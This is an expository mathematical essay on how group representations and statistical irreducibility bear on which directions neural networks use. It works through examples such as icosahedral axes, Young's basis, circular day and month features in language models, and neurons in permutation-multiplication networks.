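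The six axes through opposite corners of the icosahedron form such a set. Turning the icosahedron by a fifth of a turn about one axis moves the other five in a cycle, so they all make the same angle with it. To find this angle, let c be its cosine and apply the frame formula to one of the unit vectors. Taking the inner product with the same vector gives

1 = (3/6)(1 + 5c²),

so c² = 1/5 and the angle is about 63.4°. An analyst who insisted on perpendicular features could keep at most one of the six.

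There are two more orbits of isolated lines, the ten axes through the centres of opposite faces and the fifteen axes through the midpoints of opposite edges. The fifteen divide into five perpendicular triples, each of which is a basis for the space. A_4 permutes the lines within one triple, but the full group A_5 moves that triple to each of the other four.

### Cyclic and continuous groups

A finite group can also permute sets of lines without having any isolated ones. Z_5 rotates its plane by multiples of 72°, so every line has an orbit of five lines. Each line's stabiliser contains only the identity, which preserves every line, so we can rotate all five lines together by any angle and Z_5 still permutes them. This is the same freedom as the choice of phase for sine and cosine.

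Reflections remove this freedom. S_3 acts on its plane as the symmetry group of a triangle and has two orbits of three isolated lines, the mirror lines and the lines perpendicular to them.

Unlike a finite group, the group of rotations of space permutes no finite set of lines in an irrep of two or more dimensions, provided that the representation varies continuously with the rotation. Suppose that it did permute such a set. The group is connected, so a continuous path of rotations leads from the identity to any rotation. Along this path, each line's position varies continuously but has only finitely many possible values, so the line stays fixed. Every rotation would therefore preserve every line in the set, but an irrep of two or more dimensions has no line that every rotation preserves.

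Ganzhinov uses a related fact in one of his proofs. When a group permutes a finite set of lines, the symmetries that preserve every line form a normal subgroup with finitely many cosets. If the group is connected and acts continuously, this subgroup must be the whole group.

The stabiliser test does not help here either. Rotations about the vertical axis single out the vertical line, but every other line in space has the same kind of stabiliser, and all these lines form one infinite orbit.

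| Group and space | Dimension | Sizes of the orbits of isolated lines | Fewest lines that the group permutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| S_3 on zero-sum lists of three | 2 | 3, 3 | 3 |
| S_4 on V | 3 | 3, 4, 6 | 3 |
| S_5 on zero-sum lists of five | 4 | 5, 10, 10, 15 | 5 |
| A_5 on ordinary space | 3 | 6, 10, 15 | 6 |
| Z_5 on a plane it rotates | 2 | None | 5, from any line |
| All rotations of space | 3 | One infinite orbit | No finite set |

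### A basis from a chain of subgroups

A basis can also come from a chain of subgroups, each inside the one before. For S_4, the usual chain is S_4 ⊃ S_3 ⊃ S_2, where S_3 contains the permutations that leave object 4 in place and S_2 contains only the identity and (12).

Under S_3, V splits into the line through u3 = (1, 1, 1, −3)/√12, which S_3 fixes, and the plane spanned by u1 and u2, which is an irrep. This splitting is unique because the two parts are different irreps. Under S_2, the plane splits uniquely into the lines through u1 and u2, because the swap (12) reverses u1 and fixes u2. The chain therefore determines u1, u2 and u3 up to sign.

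The intermediate step through S_3 is necessary because the swap (12) fixes both u2 and u3, so every line in their plane is invariant under S_2 alone. Only S_3 separates u2 from u3. The chain therefore determines the line through u2, although S_4 alone does not.

Vershik and Okounkov, in *A New Approach to the Representation Theory of the Symmetric Groups. II*, describe the general method for complex representations. If an irrep of any group in the chain never contains the same irrep of the next smaller group twice, the successive splittings are unique and end in lines at the trivial group. Unit vectors along these lines form the Gelfand–Tsetlin basis. For the chain of permutation groups, this basis consists of real vectors and is the one Alfred Young had used.

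In V, we can check the basis with three sums of swaps:

X_2 = (12), X_3 = (13) + (23), X_4 = (14) + (24) + (34).

Here each swap stands for its matrix. The sums commute with one another, and u1, u2 and u3 are eigenvectors of all three.

| Eigenvalue of | u1 | u2 | u3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X_2 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| X_3 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| X_4 | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| X_2 + X_3 + X_4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The last row is constant because the sum of all six swaps commutes with S_4 and is therefore a scalar, by Schur's lemma. The individual sums can distinguish the three lines only because they depend on how we numbered the objects.

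The same eigenvalues also give the matrices. *Comparison of Gelfand-Tsetlin Bases for Alternating and Symmetric Groups* (Geetha and Prasad, 2016) states Young's formula for the swap of objects i and i + 1. For a given basis vector, let r be the eigenvalue of X_(i+1) minus that of X_i, with X_1 = 0. The swap sends the vector to 1/r times itself plus √(1 − 1/r²) times another basis vector. If r is 1 or −1, the swap sends the vector to itself or its negative, respectively. For u2 and the swap (34), r = 2 − (−1) = 3, so the coefficients are 1/3 and 2√2/3, as in the matrix calculated earlier.

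### Other chains, other bases

S_4 has 12 chains of this form, since we can remove any of the four objects first and any of the remaining three next. Each chain gives a different basis, and S_4 permutes these 12 bases.

Chains through other subgroups give bases of other kinds. Suppose that we go from S_4 to the eight permutations that preserve the division into {1, 2} and {3, 4}. This splits V into the line through w1 and the plane of w2 and w3. We can then continue in two ways:

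- The subgroup that consists of the identity, (12)(34), (13)(24) and (14)(23) splits the plane into the lines through w2 and w3.
- The subgroup that consists of the identity, (12), (34) and (12)(34) splits it into the lines through (1, −1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, −1).

Each element of the first of these two subgroups multiplies the vectors on each of the lines through w1, w2 and w3 by 1 or -1. The pattern of signs is different for each line, so this subgroup determines the three lines without the rest of the chain. It is also normal in S_4, so relabelling the objects leaves it unchanged and can only permute the sign patterns, and therefore the lines. S_3 is not normal, and relabelling the objects can turn it into the stabiliser of a different object.

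Geetha and Prasad compare Young's basis with the one from the chain of alternating groups, A_4 ⊃ A_3. V remains irreducible under A_4. A_3, which consists of the identity and the two three-cycles of objects 1, 2 and 3, still fixes u3 but rotates the plane of u1 and u2 by thirds of a turn. This plane now splits only over the complex numbers, into the lines through u1 + iu2 and u1 − iu2, so the choice of real axes within it is a convention, as on the circle.

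Vershik and Okounkov acknowledge that relying on one chain among many can seem arbitrary. They argue that the choice is worthwhile because the correspondence between irreps of S_n and Young diagrams (the arrangements of boxes that label them) depends on it. This is a good reason to use a chain in representation theory, but it doesn't imply that a network's features should lie along the resulting axes.

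A chain of subgroups can also give a basis of an irrep when the group permutes no basis of it, as S_5 ⊃ S_4 ⊃ S_3 ⊃ S_2 does for the standard irrep of S_5. Gelfand and Tsetlin introduced their bases in the 1950s for continuous groups, including rotations in any number of dimensions. For rotations of three-dimensional space, one can choose the subgroup of rotations about the vertical axis, which splits the space into the vertical line and the horizontal plane. Over the complex numbers, this subgroup also splits the plane into two lines.

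Whether such an axis is natural depends on whether the task distinguishes the subgroup. If a task treats object 4 differently from the other three, the task's symmetry group is S_3, which leaves the line spanned by u3 invariant. Data in which one object occurs more often than the others can have a similar effect. If the task treats all four objects alike, the chain adds an ordering that the task lacks. Without that ordering, S_4 still determines three sets of isolated lines, but it doesn't single out a line in any of them. Every set for S_5 or A_5 contains more directions than the space has dimensions, so the coordinates along those directions can't all vary independently.

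## Irreducible under a group versus irreducible as a distribution

Statistical independence gives another way to divide an activation space, and it needs no group. In *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*, Engels, Liao and colleagues (2024) call a feature irreducible if its probability distribution does not break up into simpler ones. This property differs from irreducibility in representation theory, and a subspace can have either one without the other.

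### Separable features and mixtures

In this definition, a feature is a function that maps some of a model's inputs to points in R^d. For example, a day-of-the-week feature is active on the words that name a day and maps each of them to a point. Inputs occur with certain probabilities, so the points have a distribution p. The feature f is reducible if some orthogonal matrix R and some shift c turn it into

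Rf + c = (a, b),

where a and b are shorter lists of coordinates that meet at least one of two conditions:

1. The lists a and b are independent, so p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). The feature is then separable.
2. With some probability w > 0, b is exactly 0, and this part of the distribution does not overlap with the rest. The feature is then a mixture.

Engels and colleagues give latitude and longitude as a possible separable feature. Their example of a mixture is a one-hot code for the language of a text, which has one coordinate per language and sets exactly one to 1. The first condition is meant to identify features that occur together without describing the same thing, and the second to identify features that share a space but are never active at once.

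Because R has to be orthogonal, the definition depends on the angles between directions. Suppose a network stores two independent quantities, each uniform between −1 and 1, along directions 60° apart. The points fill a rhombus. Perpendicular coordinates that are independent can fill a convex region only if it is a rectangle, so no choice of R separates the quantities. No line has positive probability either, so the feature counts as irreducible, although it consists of two independent one-dimensional features. Oblique coordinates would separate them. A network that stores more features than it has dimensions can't keep all their directions perpendicular, so this matters in practice.

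### Two indices

Real activations rarely meet either condition exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how close a feature comes. The separability index is

S(f) = min I(a; b),

where I is the mutual information, the number of bits that a reveals about b, and the minimum runs over all orthogonal matrices R and all ways to split the coordinates. It is 0 for a separable feature. The ε-mixture index is

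M_ε(f) = max P(|v·f + c| < ε√E[(v·f + c)²]),

where the maximum runs over all vectors v and numbers c. This is the largest share of points that lie in a thin slab around some line, plane or hyperplane. A high value suggests a mixture.

Neither index is enough by itself. With ε = 0.1, an isotropic Gaussian in the plane has a mixture index of about 0.08, because 8% of a Gaussian lies within a tenth of a standard deviation of its mean. A uniform distribution on a circle has an index of about 0.22, because a slab at the edge of the circle contains many points. By this index, the circle is more like a mixture than the Gaussian is, but the Gaussian is the reducible one because its coordinates are independent.

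Taken literally, the second condition also makes every distribution on finitely many points a mixture, because a line or hyperplane can always pass through one of the points. For example, if seven equally likely points are at the corners of a regular heptagon, a line through two corners contains 2/7 of the probability, so the mixture index is about 0.29. If the seven points were instead equally far apart in six dimensions, a hyperplane could contain six of them and the index would be 6/7. So the index can distinguish a ring of seven days from seven unrelated categories, even though both are mixtures under the strict definition.

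### Circles for days and months

To find irreducible features in language models, Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which approximate each activation vector by a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. They grouped similar directions, reconstructed the activations from one group at a time, and examined the resulting point clouds.

In layer 7 of GPT-2 small, they sorted about 25,000 directions into 1,000 groups and inspected roughly 500 groups by eye. In three of them, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each lay in order around a circle. These three ranked 9th, 28th and 15th among all 1,000 groups by S × (1 − M), averaged over several planes. In Mistral 7B, they inspected about 2,000 groups and found clear circles only for days and months. The GPT-2 circles usually appeared in the second and third principal components. The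 circle's radius changed with the first component, which tracked intensity, so the full shape was closer to a cone.

The next experiment tested whether models use the circles when prompted for the day a given number of days after another, or the month a given number of months after another.

| Model | Correct on days, out of 49 | Correct on months, out of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
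| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

GPT-2 has the circles but performs at about the level of guessing, so a circle in the activations does not show that a model can calculate with it.

For the two larger models, Engels and colleagues took the top five principal components of the activations at the day or month word and fitted a linear map from them to a unit circle. They then moved the activation to the point for another day or month and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as strongly as replacing the whole activation at that word, and usually more strongly than replacing the five components alone. They also tried points at many radii and angles in Mistral 7B, and the resulting answers indicated that the angle encodes the day.

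### Where the circles come from, and what models do with them

Later work traced the circles to the training text. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, show that the interval between two months alone determines how often they occur together, and prove that this symmetry produces the circle in word-embedding models. The geometry persisted even when they removed every sentence that named two months. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the theory to arbitrary finite groups. If a group leaves the co-occurrence statistics of a family of words unchanged, the learned embeddings consist of matrix coefficients of its irreps. For the months, the group is Z_12. For major and minor chords, it is a dihedral group, and the embeddings contain the circle of fifths. Group theory thus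 explains the planes that Engels and colleagues had found without assuming any group.

It is less certain whether models calculate on these circles. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found the circles again in Llama-3.1-8B, at the word for the day or month. But at the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, they could not reliably find a circle for the answer before layers 22 to 25, although the model had already combined the month and the number at layer 18. Their evidence suggests that the model computes an ordinary sum at layer 18, such as 6 + 8 = 14 for "six months after August", and that later layers convert 14 to February.

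To test this, Feucht and colleagues copied part of the layer-18 activation from prompts about months into prompts for plain addition. In over 60% of cases the model then output the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, and never output a month. Sums of 9 and 21 gave different outputs, although both correspond to September. The model encoded the sums on circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10 instead of 12. Setting just 28 neurons in layer 18 to zero reduced accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%.

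These results are compatible with the earlier interventions, which changed the model's representation of the month at the month word itself, before the model did any addition. But at least for Llama-3.1-8B, they count against the stronger claim of Engels and colleagues that the circles are the fundamental unit of computation in these tasks. Feucht and colleagues caution that other models may work differently, and they tested only forward steps in time.

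### One feature or several that occur together?

In a separate criticism, Chris Olah responded to Engels and colleagues in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) by asking how a multidimensional feature differs from a collection of one-dimensional features that occur together. He thought one could plausibly always describe it as such a collection, but that a single multidimensional feature may be a more natural description if the points vary continuously. For example, "midnight on Tuesday" might lie between Tuesday and Wednesday. He also asked whether such a feature has a privileged basis.

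Some evidence suggests that the representation is continuous. When Engels and colleagues gave Mistral 7B phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday", the first lay closer to Sunday on the circle and the second closer to Tuesday. Intermediate points also lower the mixture index, because less of the probability lies on any one line.

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) formalize the one-dimensional view by assuming that every activation vector is a sum of at most K directions from a fixed dictionary, with non-negative weights. They prove that if the weights vary enough, no other dictionary is equally efficient, so the directions are unique. In experiments on two text-embedding models, about 70% of the features from dictionaries of about 4,000 directions had matches in all the larger dictionaries, up to 131,072 directions. This suggests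 that many single directions are stable, but it does not rule out multidimensional features as well.

The theory also restricts how such directions could form a circle, because it requires any 2K of them to be linearly independent. If some input needs two directions, then K is at least 2, so any four directions must be independent and no three can lie in one plane. Seven separate features for the days therefore could not all lie in the plane of the circle and would also have to differ outside it. Olah similarly warns that what looks like noise outside the leading principal components may be essential to the geometry.

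### Three bits at the corners of a cube

An irreducible subspace can contain separate features. For example, suppose a network stores three independent bits, each equal to 1 or −1 with probability ½, along three perpendicular axes w1, w2 and w3. The eight equally likely combinations are the corners of a cube. If the axes are the basis of V in which every permutation in S_4 has a signed permutation matrix, then S_4 maps the set of corners to itself and leaves the distribution unchanged. V is irreducible under S_4 and the variance is the same in every direction, but the three coordinates are independent.

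The distribution even determines these axes. Let x be the vector of bits, and let p and q be perpendicular unit vectors with coordinates p_i and q_i along the axes. Multiplying out gives

E[⟨p, x⟩²⟨q, x⟩²] = 1 − 2(p_1²q_1² + p_2²q_2² + p_3²q_3²).

If ⟨p, x⟩ and ⟨q, x⟩ are independent, the left side is the product of their variances, which is 1. Then p and q can't both have a nonzero coordinate along the same axis. Now suppose ⟨p, x⟩ is independent of the projection of x onto the plane perpendicular to p. If two coordinates of p were nonzero, say p_1 and p_2, the direction of (p_2, −p_1, 0) would lie in that plane and have nonzero coordinates along the same two axes as p, which is impossible. So p lies along one of the axes.

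The same eight points have another simple description. Suppose that one of four objects, chosen at random, has a score of 2 or −2 and the others have a score of 0. After subtracting the mean of the four scores, a score of 2 for object 1 gives the activation vector w1 + w2 + w3, and the eight possible cases correspond to the eight corners. The description in terms of objects uses four directions, one of which is active at a time, while the description in terms of bits uses three that are always active. The feature is reducible under both descriptions, since it is separable along the three axes and is also a mixture of the four lines.

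The symmetries of a distribution may also include some that have no meaning for the task. If one bit records whether a sentence is a question and another whether it is in the past tense, swapping them leaves the distribution unchanged but turns tense into sentence type. Flipping a bit is a more meaningful change, but flips alone preserve each of the three axes, so the subspace is irreducible only if we also count swaps as symmetries.

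### A Gaussian in the plane

An isotropic Gaussian in the plane has the density

p(x, y) = (1/2π)e^{−(x² + y²)/2},

which is a product of a function of x and a function of y. It depends only on the distance from the origin, so it has the same form in every rotated pair of axes. The plane is irreducible under rotations, but the distribution splits into independent coordinates along any two perpendicular directions.

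The −2 in the fourth-moment formula is the value of E[x_i⁴] − 3 for the bits. For a Gaussian coordinate this value is zero, so the formula no longer rules out any pair of directions. *Separation Theorem for K-Independent Subspace Analysis with Sufficient Conditions* cites the general result that if two linear mixtures of independent variables are independent, every variable that contributes to both must be Gaussian. For the same reason, the textbook *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) allows at most one Gaussian component in its theorem on independent component analysis, a method that searches for independent coordinates.

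The Gaussian is therefore reducible as a distribution but still has no privileged basis. An analyst can split it into two one-dimensional features in infinitely many ways, and neither the group nor the data provides a reason to prefer one split over another.

### Five exclusive categories

Suppose next that an input belongs to exactly one of five equally likely categories, and that a network stores category i as e_i − (1, 1, 1, 1, 1)/5. The five points are equally far apart and span the four-dimensional standard irrep of S_5. *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (2025) notes that at most m + 1 points can be equally far apart in m dimensions, so five such points need at least four dimensions.

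The feature is not separable. If a took r values and b took s values independently, there would be rs points, and since 5 is prime, either a or b would have to be constant. The five points would then lie in fewer than four dimensions. But the feature is a mixture, because a hyperplane can contain four of the five points, which gives a mixture index of 4/5.

The simplest description of the feature uses five directions, one through each point. The coordinate along the direction for category i has one value when the input belongs to that category and a lower value otherwise. Four directions with non-negative weights cannot describe the five points. The four directions would have to be linearly independent to span the space, and because the five points add up to zero, their weights on each direction would also add up to zero. Non-negative weights add up to zero only if they are all zero. The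 number of natural features is therefore larger than the dimension of the irrep.

### A distribution that neither splits nor has symmetry

For the converse, we need a statistically irreducible distribution in a space that is reducible under the distribution's symmetry group. Let the points be uniform on the quadrilateral with corners (1, 0), (0, 1), (−2, 0) and (0, −3).

The diagonals cross at the origin, which divides one in the ratio 1:2 and the other in the ratio 1:3. Any linear map, with or without a shift, that preserves the distribution sends corners to corners and diagonals to diagonals. It also preserves ratios along a line, so it cannot exchange the diagonals or reverse either one. It therefore leaves every corner in place and is the identity. Every line is invariant under a group that contains only the identity, so the plane is reducible.

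The feature is irreducible as a distribution. If it had independent coordinates, perpendicular or oblique, its points would fill a rectangle in those coordinates and a parallelogram in the original ones. The diagonals of a parallelogram bisect each other, but the diagonals of the region this feature fills do not. The feature is also not a mixture, because every line has probability zero.

| Distribution | Irreducible under its own symmetries? | Separable? | Mixture? |
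|---|---|---|---|
| Three fair bits | Yes | Yes, along three axes | Yes |
| Isotropic Gaussian in the plane | Yes | Yes, along any perpendicular pair | No |
| Five exclusive categories | Yes | No | Yes |
| Uniform on a circle | Yes | No | No |
| Uniform on the quadrilateral | No | No | No |

### Does an irreducible subspace contain a single feature?

The bits, the Gaussian and the categories support the objection that irreps should not be treated as the units of a network's activations, because irreducibility under a group does not show that a subspace is one indivisible feature. Someone who knew only that V is irreducible under S_4 could conclude that its three dimensions belong together and miss the three independent bits in it.

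The objection is correct, but it doesn't affect the closure argument. Irreducibility proves that no coordinate in the subspace, including each of the bits, is closed under the group. When objects 1 and 2 swap places, the new second bit is the negative of the old third bit, and the old second bit contains no information about it.

The relevant notion depends on what the network computes. If it applies the group action, as in the group-multiplication networks that score answers by the trace of ρ(abc⁻¹), it needs the whole irrep. If it uses the values separately, the independent or mutually exclusive parts are the better units. Stewart (2026) similarly argues in *Geometric Factorization of Sufficient Harmonic Representations* that, in compression, the same irreducible component can be redundant when the answer does not change under the group and essential when the answer changes with it.

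Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their main definition is statistical and does not involve interventions. In an appendix they consider an alternative that depends on a task. It applies to subspaces where copying an activation's component from one prompt into another always transfers the answer too. Such a subspace is irreducible if it does not split into smaller ones that also have this property. They suggest a link with irreducible representations when the task is to multiply group elements, but do not prove it. They preferred the statistical definition because the alternative needs a specific set of prompts, which rules out searching for unknown features without supervision.

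The months show why the choice of group also needs evidence. Z_12 acts on the circle at the word for the month, but the addition that Feucht and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B does not follow that action. The calculation of whether the sum is odd or even depends on two neurons that write in opposite directions along almost the same line. Setting both to zero shifted probability towards neighbouring answers of the wrong parity. This part of the calculation needs only one direction, as does the sign representation of S_4, while the parts with periods 5 and 10 each use a plane. Neither the single direction for parity nor these planes could have been predicted from the irreducibility of the 12-month circle under Z_12.

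## Which directions trained networks use inside an irreducible subspace

An analyst needs evidence to show which group is relevant in a language model, but when a small network is trained to multiply group elements, the task determines the group. If the group is non-abelian, some of its irreps have more than one dimension even over the complex numbers, and the analyst can read from the weights which directions the network uses inside them.

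### Two accounts of the same network

Chughtai and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 128 ReLU neurons to multiply permutations of five objects. Each neuron adds a number that depends on the left permutation to a number that depends on the right one, applies ReLU, and contributes the result to the scores of all 120 possible answers. After training, 7 neurons carried the sign irrep, 119 carried the four-dimensional standard irrep, and 2 were never active.

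Chughtai and colleagues concluded that the network multiplies matrices. On their account, the input weights store ρ(a) and ρ(b), the neurons compute ρ(ab), and the output weights turn it into the trace of ρ(abc⁻¹) for each candidate answer c. To support the claim that the neurons compute ρ(ab), they changed basis in the corresponding 16-dimensional part of the activations and recovered the matrices of the standard irrep with a mean squared error below 10⁻⁸. When they removed this part, the loss rose from 2.38 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55.

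The experiment shows that the activations contain the whole irrep and that the network depends on it, but not that any direction inside the irrep is privileged. This is because the analysts chose the basis in which they wrote ρ. The same procedure would have recovered the matrix entries in any other basis, since those are linear combinations of the entries in this one.

Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks with the same architecture on S_5 and 100 on S_6, and noticed a different pattern. The number that a neuron receives from one of the two permutations usually takes only a few values, one for each coset of some subgroup H. For a function f on the group, they measured this pattern by

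C_H(f) = Σ Var(f on one coset) / Var(f on the whole group),

where the sum runs over the cosets of H. If H has k cosets, a score below 1 means that the average variance within a coset is less than 1/k of the total. With the best choice of H for each neuron, over 99.2% of neurons scored below 1, and the vast majority of those scored below 10⁻⁶. (H must have more than one element, since every function is constant on a single element.)

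On this account, each neuron tests whether the product lies in a particular coset, and the network combines many such tests to identify the answer. Apart from the sign irrep, Stander and colleagues found no evidence that the weights store the matrices of an irrep or that the neurons multiply them. They argue that the scores correlate with traces because the trace is related to the number of cosets that two permutations share. They also found that replacing ReLU with the absolute value reduced the average loss on S_5 from 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ to 3.69 × 10⁻¹³, which the matrix account had not predicted.

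### One neuron in detail

A worked example from Stander and colleagues shows which directions such a neuron uses. Let w = (4, 2, 0, −2, −4), and write στ for the permutation that applies τ first and then σ. If σ is the left permutation and τ the right one, the neuron adds

L(σ) = ⟨e_1, ρ(σ)w⟩ and R(τ) = −⟨w, ρ(τ)e_5⟩.

Since ρ(σ) moves the entry w_j to position σ(j), L(σ) is w_j for the object j that σ sends to 1. Its possible values are 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, one for each coset of the subgroup that fixes object 1. Similarly, R(τ) is −w_k, where k is the object τ sends 5 to. The sum w_j − w_k is zero exactly when j = k, which means στ sends 5 to 1, so the neuron is active only when στ does not send 5 to 1.

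The entries of w sum to zero, so replacing e_1 with e_1 − (1, 1, 1, 1, 1)/5 leaves L(σ) unchanged. The new vector points to one of the five corners of the simplex in the standard irrep, and 24 permutations fix it. The corner for object 5 plays the same role in R(τ).

The entries of w, by contrast, are all distinct, so only the identity fixes it. The permutation (15)(24) negates w, but it also negates every vector of the form (s, t, 0, −t, −s), so this symmetry does not single out the line through w. The neuron's test would work with any other five distinct values in place of 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4.

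So the neuron combines a direction from a special orbit with one that its coset structure does not determine. If we replaced e_1 with a vector whose five entries all differ, L(σ) would generally take many more than five values and would no longer be constant on the cosets.

### A full set of corners and one shared vector

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, studied how neurons of this kind fit together. For a left permutation x, a right permutation y and a candidate answer z, they found that the weights of a typical neuron have, up to scale, the form

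- left input: ⟨b, ρ(x)a⟩
- right input: −⟨a, ρ(y)b′⟩
- output: −⟨b, ρ(z)b′⟩

The vectors b and b′ belong to what Wu and colleagues call a ρ-set, a finite set of vectors that the group permutes. A complete circuit has a neuron for every pair (b, b′), and all these neurons share the vector a. In the worked example, b and b′ are the corners for objects 1 and 5, and a is w.

This description explains both earlier observations. The weights are matrix coefficients of a single irrep, and they are constant on cosets because a subgroup fixes b. Wu and colleagues also prove that, conversely, any function that belongs to a single irrep and is constant on the cosets of a subgroup has this form. Chughtai and colleagues and Stander and colleagues each found a real property of individual neurons, but neither property determines how the neurons combine.

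For the standard irrep with its five corners, we can work out the combined score. Let p = x⁻¹zy⁻¹, which is the identity exactly when z = xy. The output weight for corners i and j is −4/5 if z sends j to i, and 1/5 otherwise. Adding up all 25 neurons gives

score(z) = constant − Σ_k ReLU(a_{p(k)} − a_k),

where the constant is the same for all x, y and z. The differences a_{p(k)} − a_k sum to zero, so the penalty is half the sum of their absolute values. If the five entries of a are distinct, only p = identity has no penalty, and the correct answer wins. Only the absolute-value half of ReLU matters in this sum, so replacing ReLU with the absolute value has roughly the same effect as doubling the activations. Wu and colleagues give this as the reason for the lower loss.

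With a = w, the penalty is 2 if p swaps objects 1 and 2, but 8 if p swaps objects 1 and 5. The trace is the same for all ten swaps, so the penalty is not a trace. Averaging the score over all directions of a removes this difference and gives a multiple of the trace.

In the network that Chughtai and colleagues analysed, the scores had a correlation of 0.509 with the trace of the sign irrep and 0.767 with that of the standard irrep, so together the traces explained 84.8% of the variance. The standard trace accounted for about 79% of the variance that the sign trace left unexplained. In a single circuit built on the five corners, the trace explains 53% of the variance if a = w, and at most 57% for any choice of a. The higher figure for the trained network suggests that it combined circuits with different vectors a, or used larger orbits.

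The symmetry does not determine a, but the size of the weights gives a reason to prefer some choices. The smallest penalty for a wrong answer is the smallest gap δ between two entries of a, because a wrong answer can differ from the right one by a swap of two objects with neighbouring values. The total squared size of the weights depends on a only through its length. We may assume that a sums to zero, so

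5|a|² = Σ_{i<j} (a_i − a_j)² ≥ 50δ²,

with equality only if the entries are equally spaced, as in w. Training that favours a large margin and small weights should therefore favour equal spacing.

That still leaves 120 equally good vectors, one for each order of the entries. Replacing x by xh⁻¹ and y by hy does not change the product xy, but turns a circuit with the vector a into an equally good one with the vector ρ(h)a. The choice among them must come from the random initial weights or the random selection of training examples.

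A shared vector a also restricts the input weights. As b ranges over the five corners, the functions ⟨b, ρ(x)a⟩ span only one four-dimensional copy of the irrep within the 16-dimensional block of matrix coefficients.

### How many networks fit the account

Wu and colleagues tested their account by turning it into a proof about each trained network. Their program takes the network's weights and a label for each neuron that gives its irrep and vectors. It uses the labels to build an idealised network that follows the formulas exactly. In this network the correct answer has the same margin for every pair of inputs, so the program calculates the margin only once. It then bounds how far the real scores can be from the idealised ones and counts the pairs for which the margin exceeds this bound. This gives a guaranteed minimum accuracy, even if the labels are wrong.

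For 100 networks trained on S_5, the program took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for checking all 14,400 pairs. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 networks but gave no guarantee for roughly half. A similar program based only on cosets gave no guarantee for any network, although Wu and colleagues point out that some of its worst-case assumptions may have been stricter than necessary.

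Many failures had one of two visible causes. In some networks the vector a differed between neurons, though the different vectors still lay in a two-dimensional subspace. These networks tended to have larger weights and a higher loss. In other networks, some pairs (b, b′) had no neuron. For the 55% of networks with neither problem, the average guarantee was 91.7%. At least one problem occurred in 48% of the networks trained on S_4 and 78% of those trained on A_5, so the account is far from complete.

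Wu and colleagues also reran the experiments that Stander and colleagues had offered as causal evidence for cosets, this time on addition modulo 53. Since 53 is prime, the only subgroups are the trivial one and the whole group, so a network cannot solve this task with cosets. The interventions still had the same kinds of effects. For example, replacing ReLU with the absolute value reduced the average loss from 0.0711 to 0.0045. The interventions therefore only weakly support the coset account.

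### Why ReLU needs whole orbits

ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which restricts how a symmetry can act on a layer. Suppose that an invertible matrix A commutes with ReLU, so that A·ReLU(v) = ReLU(Av) for every v. Setting v = e_j shows that column j of A has no negative entries. For v = e_j − e_k, row i gives

A_ij = ReLU(A_ij − A_ik).

If A_ij is positive, A_ik must therefore be zero, so each row has at most one positive entry. Because A is invertible, every row and column has exactly one. This means A can only permute the neurons and scale their activations by positive numbers.

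Suppose neuron i of a layer measures the coordinate of a vector in an irrep along the unit vector b_i, and each symmetry acts on the layer by the same matrix before and after ReLU. Then each symmetry must permute the neurons, and hence the vectors b_i, so the layer contains the whole orbit of each b_i.

In an irrep of dimension d > 1, the orbit of any nonzero vector spans the space and sums to zero, so it contains at least d + 1 vectors. An orthonormal basis therefore can't be a whole orbit, even if the group permutes the basis vectors up to sign.

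ReLU treats b and −b differently. A group that permutes a set of lines may also reverse some of them, and a ReLU layer then needs a separate neuron for each direction of a reversed line. In the three-dimensional irrep V of S_4, the smallest set of lines that the group permutes has three lines, and each can be reversed, so the layer needs six neurons. The four corners of the tetrahedron lie on four lines, but no permutation reverses any of them, so four neurons are enough.

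| Irrep | Dimension | Fewest lines | Fewest vectors | Neurons for all pairs (b, b′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V of S_4 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 16 |
| Standard irrep of S_5 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| Standard irrep of S_5 times the sign | 4 | 5 | 10 | 100 |
| Either three-dimensional irrep of A_5 | 3 | 6 | 12 | 144 |

The weights that Wu and colleagues examined contain such orbits. One network trained on S_4 had vectors b at the four corners of a tetrahedron, and another trained on A_5 had them at the twelve corners of an icosahedron.

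The size of the orbit may also affect which irreps a network learns. Across 50 networks trained on S_5, Chughtai and colleagues found the sign and standard irreps most often. The product of the two was less common, although it has the same dimension as the standard irrep. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the number of neurons a complete circuit needs, which is 25 for the standard irrep and 100 for its product with the sign. The six-dimensional irrep has no orbit smaller than 20, so it would need 400 neurons. Chughtai and colleagues never found it in these networks, which had 128 hidden neurons.

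Orbit size does not fully explain how common each irrep is in trained networks. The smallest orbits of the two five-dimensional irreps have 6 and 10 vectors, so the irreps need 36 and 100 neurons respectively, yet Chughtai and colleagues describe them as about equally common. (Wu and colleagues list 12 vectors for the second orbit, but the stabiliser they name has 12 elements and therefore 120/12 = 10 cosets.)

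The argument depends on the symmetry acting by the same matrix before and after ReLU. If the two matrices can differ, nine neurons are enough for the icosahedron. Each of the six axes has one neuron, and three of them have a second neuron for the opposite direction. On those three axes, the difference between the two neurons' outputs is the coordinate along the axis. The three coordinates, together with the single neuron on each of the other axes, determine what an opposite neuron there would output.

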